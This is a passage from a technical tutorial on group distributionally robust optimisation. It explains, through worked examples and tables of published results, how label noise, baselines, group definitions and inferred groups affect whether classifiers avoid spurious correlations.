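Unequal label noise can undo this. In a made-up example, two hospitals collect chest scans. A mark left by the scanner agrees with the true diagnosis in 95% of the scans at the northern hospital and 80% at the southern one. The visible signs of disease agree with it in 90% at both. The southern hospital records every diagnosis correctly, but a random 30% of the northern hospital's labels are wrong. Measured against the recorded labels, a classifier that follows the mark and one that follows the signs make these errors:

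| | Follow the mark | Follow the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the northern hospital | 32% | 34% |
| Error at the southern hospital | 20% | 10% |
| Average error | 26% | 22% |
| Worst error | 32% | 34% |
| Worst regret | 10 points | 2 points |

ERM with equal amounts of data relies on the signs. The wrong labels cause group DRO to put all its weight on the northern hospital, so it relies on the mark, which is the spurious feature.

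The cases so far suggest where group DRO without a baseline will put its weight.

| How the environments differ | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|
| Only in how reliable the spurious feature is | Where it is least reliable |
| The spurious correlation is stronger where the label is noisier or has a larger scale | Often where the correlation is strongest |
| One environment has much noisier labels | To the noisy labels, whatever the spurious feature does there |
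| The feature's effect has opposite signs | Shared between environments with opposite signs, not always in the proportions that cancel the feature |

One can also predict the outcome before running group DRO by training a separate model on each environment, subtracting the baselines, and finding the environment whose own model has the highest adjusted risk on held-out data. If that model's adjusted risk is no higher in any other environment, all the weight will go to the environment it was trained on. No predictor can have a lower adjusted risk in that environment, so none can have a lower maximum. In the regression example, the model for $s=20$ has a risk of 0.952 in its own environment and 0.930 in the other, so the condition holds. If the model's adjusted risk is higher in another environment, the weight will be shared.

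### Minimax regret optimisation

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest regret instead of the largest risk:

$$\min_f \max_e \Big[R^e(f) - \min_{f'} R^e(f')\Big]$$

In the motivating example, group DRO puts its weight on the noisier of two distributions. The task is to guess a number under squared error. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only permitted guesses are 0.3 and 0.6.

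| Guess | Risk on the constant 0.1 | Risk on the coin flips | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6, which is only slightly better than 0.3 for the coin flips and much worse for the constant. It does so because the variance of the coin flips adds 0.25 to their risk at any guess, so they determine the maximum risk. Regret subtracts this variance, so minimising the maximum regret gives 0.3.

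The algorithm alternates between training the best predictor for the current mixture of environments and multiplying each environment's weight by an exponential of that predictor's regret there. To compute regret, it estimates the lowest achievable risk in each environment by training a separate predictor on that environment's data. It outputs an average of the predictors from all rounds.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimax regret leads to what they consider the worse choice. One predictor has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Group DRO selects the second predictor. Minimax regret selects the first because a third predictor has zero risk on the first distribution, so the tiny difference between the first two predictors there decides the choice. The third predictor has a risk of 1 on the second distribution, so it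 isn't a realistic option for both.

The limit on mixtures also applies to minimax regret. Agarwal and Zhang prove that its solution is what ERM would learn on some weighting of the distributions. In the regression example, that solution still gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.934.

A further problem arises when the environments contain a spurious feature, because the best predictor for each environment can use it. The baseline is therefore low where the feature works well and high where it fails, and subtracting it removes the signal that makes group DRO put weight on the environment where the feature fails. In Colored MNIST with the log loss, minimising the largest regret gives a colour coefficient of 1.76, compared with 1.39 for group DRO and 1.73 for ERM. Adding an environment in which colour is uninformative makes group DRO drop colour completely, but minimax regret still gives it a coefficient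 of 0.94.

Regret therefore corrects well for differences in noise between environments, but poorly when some environments are hard because the spurious feature fails there. An alternative baseline is the risk of a model trained without the suspected feature. The adjusted risk is then highest where the feature improves prediction least. This baseline puts the weight on the smallest $s$ in the regression example, selects the signs in the hospital example, and leaves the group DRO solution unchanged in Colored MNIST. But anyone who can train a baseline model without the feature could usually train the final predictor without it too.

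### Estimating the lowest achievable loss

The lowest achievable risk is unknown in practice. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate it for medical data in which patients have had different tests. Each group consists of patients with the same tests. A group with less informative tests has a higher loss even under the best possible model, so raw losses are not comparable. Their main procedure works as follows for each group:

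1. Split the group's training data into several parts and set one aside.
2. Choose a type of model by cross-validation on the remaining parts, and train it on them.
3. Measure its loss on the part set aside, repeat this for every part, and average the results.
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, but do not go below zero.

The margin makes the estimate more likely to be too low than too high. If the estimate is too high, the group appears to have less room for improvement than it does and gets too little weight. An error shared by all the groups doesn't affect the solution, which depends only on differences between baselines.

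The method's main weakness is that its estimates are unreliable for small groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which makes the hospital's loss look 0.21 further from its optimum. In an experiment where four hospitals shared no features, the method had a worst excess loss of 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives, and Konti and colleagues name the unreliable estimates as a likely cause. The correction can also be unnecessary. In a national health survey, the estimates for the three groups differed by only 0.04, and ordinary group DRO on the features common to all groups had a lower worst-group loss than the method (0.523 against 0.548).

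### Noisy and tiny groups

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) use three synthetic experiments to show how group DRO can put its weight on the wrong groups. In each experiment, they trained a linear classifier on three groups and recorded the group weights over 400 passes through the data. They compared group DRO with their own method, Common Gradient Descent, which favours groups whose training also helps the others.

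In the noise experiment, two groups had 450 examples each and one had 100. The correct rule was the same in all three, but 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups were wrong. That group's loss stayed the highest, and group DRO trained on it alone. Common Gradient Descent spread its weight more widely.

In the rotation experiment, the groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples. The correct boundary between the classes rotated by 30 degrees from one group to the next, so the best compromise was the middle group's boundary. Group DRO approached that boundary by dividing its weight equally between the two outer groups, one of which had only two examples. Common Gradient Descent put most of its weight on the middle group.

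In the spurious-feature experiment, the groups had 490, 490 and 20 examples. An extra feature always matched the label in the first large group, matched it 60% of the time in the second, and always contradicted it in the small group. The genuine features were only 60% accurate in the first large group, so over all the data the genuine and extra features were about equally predictive, at roughly 80%. Group DRO balanced its weight between the first large group and the small group, while Common Gradient Descent concentrated on the second large group.

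| Experiment | Group sizes | Worst-group test loss, group DRO | Worst-group test loss, Common Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 450, 450, 100 | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Rotation | 499, 499, 2 | 0.77 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| Spurious feature | 490, 490, 20 | 0.70 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.06 |

In two of the experiments, group DRO's loss on its worst group was no better than 0.69, the loss from giving every label a probability of 50%. Piratla and colleagues attribute the difference between the two strategies to the weight that group DRO puts on a tiny, noisy group, not to the spurious feature. They write that both strategies "could avoid the spurious third feature", because the groups contained it in both directions.

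The effective number of examples shows how severe this is. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and weight $q_g$, this number is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_g q_g^2/n_g}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all of them count equally, and it shrinks when a few carry most of the weight. With half the weight on the small group, it is about 77 in the spurious-feature experiment and 8 in the rotation experiment, out of 1,000 examples each. The learned coefficients then depend heavily on which few examples the small group contains. Consistent with this, the coefficients that group DRO learned in the spurious-feature experiment had about four times the variance between runs of those that Common Gradient Descent learned.

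A common adjustment concentrates the weight further by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. The reasoning is sound, because the training loss underestimates the true loss more in small groups. But with $C=1$, the adjustment adds 0.22 to the loss of a group of 20 examples and only 0.05 to that of a group of 490, so it moves weight toward the groups with the fewest examples to support it.

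Piratla and colleagues repeated the experiments with handwritten digits and a deep network, using groups of 4,900, 4,900 and 200 images. With noisy labels, the worst-group accuracy was 85.9% for group DRO and 88.8% for their method. The figures were 80.6% and 85.0% with rotated digits, and 95.0% and 96.4% with a spurious colour. Their method again did better in each case, but only by 1.4 percentage points with the spurious colour.

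### How Common Gradient Descent chooses groups

Group DRO looks only at the size of each group's loss. Common Gradient Descent asks how much a training step on one group would lower the losses of all the groups together. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the loss gradient $g_i$ of every group $i$.
2. Compute the inner product of $g_i$ with the sum of all the gradients. To a first approximation, it is proportional to the fall in the total loss after a small step on group $i$ alone.
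3. Multiply the group's weight by an exponential of this number, $\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i \exp\big(\eta_\alpha \langle g_i, \sum_j g_j\rangle\big)$, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Update the parameters with the weighted average of the gradients.

Suppose a model has one coefficient for a genuine feature and one for a spurious feature. The gradients are $(1,2)$ in a group where the spurious feature matches the label, $(1,-2)$ where it contradicts the label, and $(2,0)$ where it is uninformative. Their sum is $(4,0)$, because the spurious parts cancel. The inner products of the three gradients with this sum are 4, 4 and 8, so the weight moves to the group where the spurious feature is uninformative, regardless of that group's loss.

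Gradients vary a lot in size during training, so in practice Piratla and colleagues replace each inner product with $\sqrt{\ell_i\ell_j}\cos(g_i,g_j)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss of group $i$. If the gradients of different groups are perpendicular, the only term left for each group is its own loss, so the weights follow the same rule as in group DRO.

The cancellation in the example requires groups with opposite correlations. If the spurious feature helps in every group, its gradients all point the same way, and it counts as a common feature. Piratla and colleagues expect their method, Common Gradient Descent, to favour the least spurious group when the training groups include both positive and negative spurious correlations. They also prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, the method converges to a stationary point of the equally weighted average of the group losses. In the regression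 example, that weighting gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.938. The method can therefore avoid wasting weight on noise, but it cannot remove a correlation that is strong in every group.

### Label noise together with a spurious correlation

Real datasets can have both wrong labels and spurious correlations. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares group DRO with the paper's own method, POTER, on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with randomly flipped training labels. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the label here is blond hair. The table shows the worst-group accuracy.

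| Flipped labels | Waterbirds, group DRO | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, group DRO | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 89.4% | 66.9% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 87.9% | 59.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 85.3% | 54.8% | 78.2% |

A rough calculation shows why even 10% label noise could do so much damage on Waterbirds. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land and about 3,500 landbirds on land. Flipping 10% of the labels would mislabel about 350 of these landbirds as waterbirds. If the groups come from the recorded labels, the "waterbird on land" group would then contain roughly 50 waterbirds and 350 landbirds. Most of its labels would be wrong, so its loss would be high and group DRO would give it weight.

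POTER chooses weights by comparing the training data with a reference set, rather than by using the loss. It builds the reference set mainly from the rare groups in a validation set with correct labels and known groups. Within each recorded class, it uses optimal transport to find the way of moving the training data onto the reference set that minimizes the total squared distance between image features from a pretrained network. This gives each training example a score $f_i$ for how much extra mass on it would raise that total. The example's weight is proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. The model is then trained as usual on the weighted data.

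A landbird on land mislabeled as a waterbird looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. On the original Waterbirds labels, where a uniform weight would be 1, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, and 0.31 for landbirds on land. When Jo and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels only in the rare groups, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds, while a method that corrects labels using similar images fell to 7.5%.

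This comparison favours POTER in one respect, because POTER sets its training weights using the clean validation set. It also needs reference images that break the spurious correlation. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when the validation set lacks some of the groups, so POTER offers little help when the same correlation holds throughout the data.

### What to log during training

A useful log for each environment includes the loss on training and held-out data, the baseline, the difference between them, and the environment weight. The effective number of examples can be calculated from the weights and group sizes. If a feature is suspected to be spurious, the log should also include how much the predictions change when only that feature changes, as an estimate of its coefficient.

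The weights contain the history of the training, not just the current losses. In the standard group DRO update, with equal starting weights and regular updates of both environments,

$$\log\frac{q_1}{q_2} = \eta_q \sum_t \big(\ell_{1,t} - \ell_{2,t}\big),$$

where $\ell_{1,t}$ and $\ell_{2,t}$ are the two environments' losses in round $t$. In the regression example, a model that starts with both coefficients at zero has risks of 40 at $s=20$ and 20 at $s=10$. With a step size of 0.1, a single round makes the weight on $s=20$ more than seven times as large as the other. Near the solution, the losses differ by only about 0.02, and it takes some 440 rounds to change the ratio by a factor of 2.7. An early jump in the weights may therefore reflect only the scale of the labels, and it can persist for a long time.

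Konti and colleagues reduce such effects by updating the weights with a running average of each group's loss. They start this average at the group's estimated lowest loss, so every group begins with zero excess loss.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One environment keeps nearly all the weight, and a model trained on it alone has about the same loss there | The environment is hard for every model | A sample of its labels by hand, and the scale of its label |
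| The environment with the weight has almost no regret, but another has some | Noise or scale determines the maximum | The result with a different baseline |
| Two or more environments share the weight and have equal adjusted losses | Training has reached a compromise | Whether the suspected feature still affects predictions |
| The effective number of examples is small, and results differ between random seeds | A tiny group dominates | The held-out loss of that group, and the result with a cap on its weight |
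| Weights barely move and all training losses are near zero | The model has memorised the data | Stronger regularisation or earlier stopping |
| Weights swing back and forth | Small batches or a large step size | A running average of the losses |

In the regression example, group DRO puts all the weight on $s=20$. The trained model has zero regret there and a regret of 0.02 at $s=10$. More training on $s=20$ cannot improve the model in that environment, so the weight now only keeps the $X_2$ coefficient at 0.952.

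The weights alone do not show whether group DRO is reducing the model's reliance on a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds with correct labels, the weight moves to rare groups with high losses, and the model relies less on the background. In the hospital example, the weight also moves to the data with the highest loss, but the model relies more on the scanner's mark. Plotting the model's response to the suspected feature next to the weights distinguishes the two cases. If that response grows as the weight concentrates on an environment, that environment's labels and baseline are the first things to check.

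## Dividing the data into groups that break the correlation

Dividing the same examples differently can let group DRO remove a correlation that it would keep if each environment were a group. In their 2025 work on hierarchical ambiguity sets, Jo and colleagues trained on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, with one group for each combination of label and colour. Group DRO classified 73.1% of its worst test group correctly, close to the shape rule's 75%, compared with 3.4% for ERM. They chose settings using validation images in which colour and label were uncorrelated, which a real project may not have.

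### Why the groups need both label and attribute

When each combination of a binary label and a binary attribute has its own group, as in Waterbirds, group DRO can mix the four groups in any proportions. Mixing them equally makes the attribute uninformative about the label. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, call this way of grouping the data a clean partition. In an imperfect partition, groups contain several combinations, and no mixture of the groups produces the balanced distribution.

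With a clean partition of Colored MNIST, the shape rule is the best predictor for the balanced mixture and is wrong on 25% of the images in every group. It therefore meets the equal-risk condition, and group DRO selects it.

Dividing the data by only the label or only the attribute doesn't break the correlation. When each Colored MNIST environment is split by label, colour still agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in every group, and so in every mixture of the groups. Groups based only on the attribute fail for a different reason. Zhou and colleagues used a set of 100,000 tweets labelled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal, and grouped them by which of four varieties of English a classifier had assigned. Annotators had marked 60% of the tweets in African American English as abusive, but only 18% of those in White-aligned English. Reweighting the groups changes how often the model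 sees each variety, but not these percentages. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 35.2% with these groups, about the same as ERM's 34.3%, but 56.0% with groups based on both label and variety.

### Two groups that no weighting can fix

Zhou and colleagues give a small example with a label $Y$ and a spurious attribute $S$. The table shows 100 examples from each group, assuming both values of $S$ are equally common within each group.

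| | $S=0, Y=0$ | $S=0, Y=1$ | $S=1, Y=0$ | $S=1, Y=1$ | $S$ agrees with $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 75% |
| Group 2 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75% |

With a weight of $w$ on group 1, the attribute agrees with the label at a rate of

$$0.75\,w + 0.75\,(1-w) = 0.75.$$

An uninformative attribute would agree 50% of the time, because $S$ is 0 in half the examples of each group. No choice of $w$ brings the mixture's agreement rate any closer to 50%.

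Counterexamples make up a quarter of each group. Giving more weight to those with $S=1$ and $Y=0$, which are in group 2, would teach the model not to infer $Y=1$ from $S=1$. But the weight applies to the whole group, where every example with $S=0$ has $Y=0$, so it also strengthens the association between $S=0$ and $Y=0$. If the counterexamples in both groups counted three times as much as the other examples, all four combinations of $S$ and $Y$ would carry equal weight and the correlation would disappear.

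### Weights on examples within groups

Group-conditional DRO, the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, therefore gives weights to individual examples as well as to groups:

1. At every training step, raise the weights of the groups with the highest losses, up to a limit of $1/\alpha$ times each group's share of the data.
2. After each pass through the data, or when worst-group accuracy on validation data falls, sort the examples in each group by loss.
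3. Multiply the weights of the examples with the highest losses by $1/\beta$, and the weights of the rest by $n_g/N$, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $N$ the size of the whole dataset.
4. Train on each example's loss, multiplied by its group weight and its own weight.

The proportion of a group that gets the higher weight is

$$\frac{\beta\,(N-n_g)}{N-\beta n_g},$$

which is smaller for larger groups. In the two-group example with $\beta=0.4$, it is 25%, and the two multipliers are 2.5 and 0.5. If the examples with the highest losses are the counterexamples, their share of the weight rises from 25% to 62.5%. That is more than the 50% needed, but the losses change during training, and the next sorting can shift the weights back. A high loss can also come from a wrong label, so the method may put weight on noise within a group.

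Zhou and colleagues tested the method with three imperfect partitions. They divided CelebA's photographs into two groups, each containing several combinations of hair colour and gender. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a spurious sign of contradiction. They divided MNLI into three groups, the first of which contains the sentences without negation. In the second, "nobody" and "nothing" always accompany contradictions while "no" and "never" do not, and in the third this is reversed. They grouped the tweets by variety of English. The table shows the worst-group accuracy, which they always measured on the clean groups.

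| | CelebA | MNLI | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.1% | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Group DRO, clean groups | 86.1% | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Group DRO, imperfect groups | 42.9% | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| Group-conditional DRO, imperfect groups | 82.9% | 75.3% | 48.4% |

With imperfect groups, group DRO was no better than ERM on MNLI and only slightly better on the other two datasets. Group DRO put most of its weight on the MNLI sentences without negation, while group-conditional DRO gave more weight to sentences that contain negation but are not contradictions. The improvement from group-conditional DRO came with lower average accuracy than group DRO on two datasets, 89.3% compared with 95.8% on CelebA and 72.0% compared with 79.6% on the tweets. Zhou and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy on the clean groups of the validation set, so the method still needed attribute labels there.

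They also grouped the tweets without using any attribute, by clustering them into eight sets of similar sentences. With these groups, group DRO reached 32.8% and group-conditional DRO 45.1%, with a spread of 6.8 points between runs.

### A cancelling mixture that group DRO misses

The CelebA partition differs from the two-group example, because one of its mixtures does remove the correlation.

| | Dark-haired men | Dark-haired women | Blond men | Blond women |
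|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 65,487 | 22,880 | 0 | 22,880 |
| Group 2 | 1,387 | 48,749 | 1,387 | 0 |

Blond hair is correlated with being a woman in group 1 and with being a man in group 2. In a mixture that puts a weight of about 0.31 on group 1, 8% of the men and 8% of the women are blond, so gender doesn't predict hair colour. Group DRO could have used this mixture, but its worst-group accuracy was only 2.8 points above ERM's.

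A rough calculation suggests why. For a predictor that uses only gender and minimises the log loss, the hardest mixture puts a weight of about 0.68 on group 1. Group 1 also makes up 68% of the data, so group DRO would learn nearly the same reliance on gender as ERM. A real network also receives information about hair, which could change the weights. Even the cancelling mixture might not have helped much, because blond men make up less than 2% of it and a model would usually predict dark hair when the evidence was unclear.

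### Using one environment's mistakes to divide another

If nobody has recorded the spurious attribute, differences between environments can still reveal it. Predict then Interpolate, a method from 2021, trains a classifier on one environment and uses it to divide another into examples it gets right and examples it gets wrong. Bao, Chang and Barzilay explain in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2022) that if the spurious correlation is stronger in the first environment, the classifier relies on it too much and makes mistakes on examples in the second environment where the correlation doesn't hold.

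In Colored MNIST, a classifier trained on the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time learns to predict from colour. Its predictions split the 80% environment into images it gets right, where colour always agrees with the label, and images it gets wrong, where colour never does. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups. Colour is uncorrelated with the label in an equal mixture of the groups, so group DRO learns to predict from shape, even though nobody has specified which feature is spurious.

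A classifier that also uses the shape might seem likely to produce subsets in which the shape's correlation is reversed too. A short calculation shows when this does not happen. It needs four assumptions:

- The two labels are equally common in both environments.
- Colour and shape are independent given the label.
- The classifier has learned the true label probabilities in its own environment.
- It draws each prediction at random from those probabilities.

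Let $L_i$ be the log-odds coefficient of colour in the classifier's own environment and $L_j$ its coefficient in the environment to be divided. As before, $c$ and $s$ are $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which label the colour and the shape point to. An example lands in the "wrong" subset with the probability that the classifier gives to the other label. The log-odds of label 1 in that subset are therefore

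$$(c\,L_j + s\log 3) - (c\,L_i + s\log 3) = c\,(L_j - L_i).$$

Shape cancels because its relation to the label is the same in both environments. With a classifier from the 90% environment and images from the 80% environment, the colour coefficient is $1.39 - 2.20 = -0.81$. Colour then agrees with the label in 31% of the images the classifier gets wrong and 95% of those it gets right. Group DRO on these two subsets would learn a coefficient of 0.45 for shape and $-0.19$ for colour, so shape would determine all its decisions.

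The result depends on which environment trains the classifier and which one it divides. If a classifier trained on the 80% environment divides the 90% one, the coefficient is $+0.81$ and colour still helps predict the label in the wrong subset. If the correlation is equally strong in both environments, the coefficient is zero and neither feature helps in the wrong subset. Group DRO would then put all its weight on that subset and learn to give every label a probability of 50%.

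Another risk arises because ordinary classifiers predict the more likely label instead of drawing one at random. A classifier trained in an environment where colour agreed with the label only 70% of the time would rely on shape. Its mistakes in the 90% environment would then be the images with misleading shapes. Shape would correlate with the label in opposite directions among the mistakes and the correct predictions, while colour would agree with it 90% of the time in both, so group DRO would rely on colour and ignore shape. It helps to look at a sample of the mistakes before using such groups, to see what they have in common.

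Bao and colleagues extend the idea to a task that has only one environment, with the help of a related task that has several. They prove that, among examples with the same label, two sufficiently large batches that the classifier gets right have more similar spurious features on average than a right batch and a wrong one. The proof relies on the assumptions of the 2021 method. Their procedure then has four steps:

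1. Train a classifier on each environment of the related task and divide the other environments by its mistakes.
2. Train a representation that places batches with the same outcome close together and batches with different outcomes far apart.
3. Apply this representation to the main task and cluster the examples of each label separately.
4. Run group DRO on the clusters.

Across 12 pairs of tasks, the method's accuracy was 22.9% above the best alternative's and 0.3% below that of a model with direct access to the spurious features. Reusing the related task's classifier failed because its internal representation still contained the spurious features, even when its predictions did not depend on them.

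### Inferring groups without environments

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) requires no predefined environments. It starts from a reference model that is supposed to rely on the spurious feature, often an ordinary ERM model. It then divides the data into two groups so that the relation between the spurious feature and the label differs as much as possible between them. In effect, this separates the majority of examples, which fit the correlation, from the minority that don't.

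*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) compares several methods that use group labels only in the validation set. "Just Train Twice" gives more weight to examples that an ERM model misclassifies. SSA infers the missing group labels and then applies group DRO. In the paper's own method, a classifier estimates the probability that an image has each background, and each example counts towards several groups in proportion to these probabilities, so a picture of a shoreline doesn't have to be placed entirely in the "land" or the "water" group. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

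| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Group probabilities | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO with all group labels | 90.7% | 88.7% |

With group labels for only 5% of the validation images, Ghosal and Li's method still reached 89.2% and 89.4%. Labelling a small sample by attribute can therefore work nearly as well as labelling everything, provided someone knows which attribute to label.

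Methods that don't know the attribute need an assumption about what makes a feature spurious. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, assume that it is the stronger feature in the model's representation. They identify an example as part of the minority if it lies closer to the average of another class than to that of its own. In their mathematical model, the spurious feature agrees with the label at a rate $\rho$ and is $B$ times as large as the useful feature. The method then separates the minority correctly if

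$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1.$$

A spurious feature is detected only if it is at least 1.12 times as large as the useful one when agreement is 90%, and at least 2.24 times as large when agreement is 60%.

Bao and colleagues point to a more basic limit, that no method can identify the spurious feature from images and labels alone. If the task in Colored MNIST were to name the colour, the digit's shape would be spurious, but methods that find groups from only the images and labels would still produce a model that ignores colour. The information about which feature is spurious has to come from environments, a labelled sample or knowledge of the task.

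### When there are several spurious features

Dividing the data into a majority and a minority group can break one spurious correlation and leave another intact. Suppose that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, a small patch in the corner of the image 80% of the time, and the digit's shape 75% of the time, and that the three are independent given the label. A reference model that follows colour divides the images into those whose colour agrees with the label and those whose colour doesn't. The patch agrees with the label 80% of the time in both groups, and therefore in every mixture of them. Group DRO can stop the model from using colour, but the model will then follow the patch, which is more reliable than the shape.

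*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves a result like this for two binary spurious features that are independent given the label. The majority and minority groups do not expose the weaker feature, and the best classifier under an invariance objective depends on it. Invariance objectives penalise differences between groups instead of minimising the largest risk.

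They propose two criteria that groups have to meet. The first is falsity exposure, which concerns any function $h$ of the spurious features $X_{sp}$. If its relation to the label is the same in every group, so that

$$P(Y \mid h(X_{sp}), g) = P(Y \mid h(X_{sp}), g') \quad \text{for all groups } g, g',$$

then $h$ must carry no information about the label. In the example above, the patch violates this criterion.

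The second criterion is label balance, which requires the labels to occur in the same proportions in every group. Without it, even a good feature can seem to have a different relationship to the label in each group. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL to MNLI, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other. If a feature as reliable as the digit's shape indicated the first label, it would be right about 90% of the time in one group and 34% in the other, so an invariance objective would penalise a model for using it.

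The SCILL method divides the data according to the reference model's predictions. It keeps splitting a group at the median prediction while a statistical test finds that predictions within the group differ between labels. It then reweights the examples so that each group has the same label proportions. Reweighting also removes the correlation when groups are based only on an attribute. For example, if the same proportion of tweets in each variety of English were abusive, the variety would no longer help to predict abuse.

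Chen and colleagues tested SCILL on digits with a spurious colour and a spurious patch, where label noise again limits the shape rule to about 75% accuracy. These are the test accuracies with one of their four invariance penalties, when settings are chosen without data from the test distribution.

| Groups | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 50.6% |
| Inferred majority and minority (EIIL) | 51.0% |
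| True majority and minority | 50.7% |
| SCILL | 67.5% |
| SCILL with a perfect model of the spurious features | 70.9% |

Mistakes in the inferred groups cannot explain EIIL's result, because using the true majority and minority groups did no better. On a language test in which shared words no longer signal that one sentence follows from another, SCILL reached 69.8%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM. SCILL's guarantee requires a reference model that makes the best possible use of spurious features and uses no others, but an ERM model usually picks up some useful features too.

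### Groups that become too small

Recording every spurious attribute would avoid these inference problems, but it would create many groups. With $k$ binary attributes and two labels, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups, or 2,048 for ten attributes. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) argues that reweighting methods scale badly for this reason.

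The rarest combinations of attributes quickly become rarer as more attributes are added. Waterbirds has 1,113 training images of waterbirds, and the background is misleading in 56 of them. Suppose a second attribute, such as lighting, were also misleading in 5% of the images, independently of the background. Only about three waterbird images would then be misleading in both ways. Giving each of the four combinations a quarter of the weight would reduce the effective number of waterbird images to about 40.

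One reply is to let the groups overlap, with one set defined by label and background and another by label and lighting, rather than a group for every combination. This needs only $4k$ groups for $k$ attributes, or 40 for ten. For the waterbirds in this example, one can put 47.5% of the weight on images with a misleading background, 47.5% on those with misleading lighting, and split the remaining 5% equally between the other two groups. If the landbirds have the same mixture, the attributes don't help predict the label, alone or together. The three rarest images then carry about 5% of the weight instead of 25%, and the effective number of images rises to about 117.

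Bender and colleagues instead create the missing examples. A generative model edits an image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, either a person or another model, then checks whether the edit changed the true class. The method adds the edited image to the training data with the correct label and retrains the classifier. If the edit only added or removed a copyright tag, for instance, the new image is a counterexample to the correlation between the tag and the label.

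Bender and colleagues compared this method with group DRO on 1,000 training images, mostly with a strong spurious correlation. They measured average accuracy over the four groups, not worst-group accuracy. On smiling faces with a spurious copyright tag, their method reached 79.6% and group DRO reached 56.3%. On tissue images from different hospitals, the figures were 78.7% and 72.6%. The method works even when the training data contain no counterexamples, where no reweighting could help. Most of these experiments used a teacher model trained on data without the spurious correlation, and someone who has such data could often use it directly. Bender and colleagues also claim that their method easily handles several spurious attributes, but each of their experiments targets only one known attribute.

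### Small groups that misrepresent new data

A rare group can also be a poor sample of the cases it stands for. The hierarchical ambiguity sets of Jo and colleagues address this by letting the distribution within each group shift as well as the proportions between groups. The shift applies to $z(X)$, the network's internal representation of an example just before its final layer. Training minimises

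$$\max_q \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_g\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(X)\|\le \epsilon_g} \ell(z',Y)\Big], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where $z'$ is a shifted representation and $\ell$ is the loss when the final layer receives it. Each example can move by at most $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that raises its loss most, while its label stays the same. Smaller groups have a larger radius. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

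To test the method, Jo and colleagues made the rarest group differ between training and testing. In Colored MNIST, they rotated that group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the group contained only waterfowl such as mallards in training and only seabirds such as gulls in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

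| | Group DRO, no shift | Group DRO, shift | Hierarchical method, no shift | Hierarchical method, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The new method recovers 12 of the 30 points that group DRO loses on CelebA. The Waterbirds figures use corrected labels because the original dataset lists three landbird species as waterbirds, an error that made the shifted test look easier than the original test.

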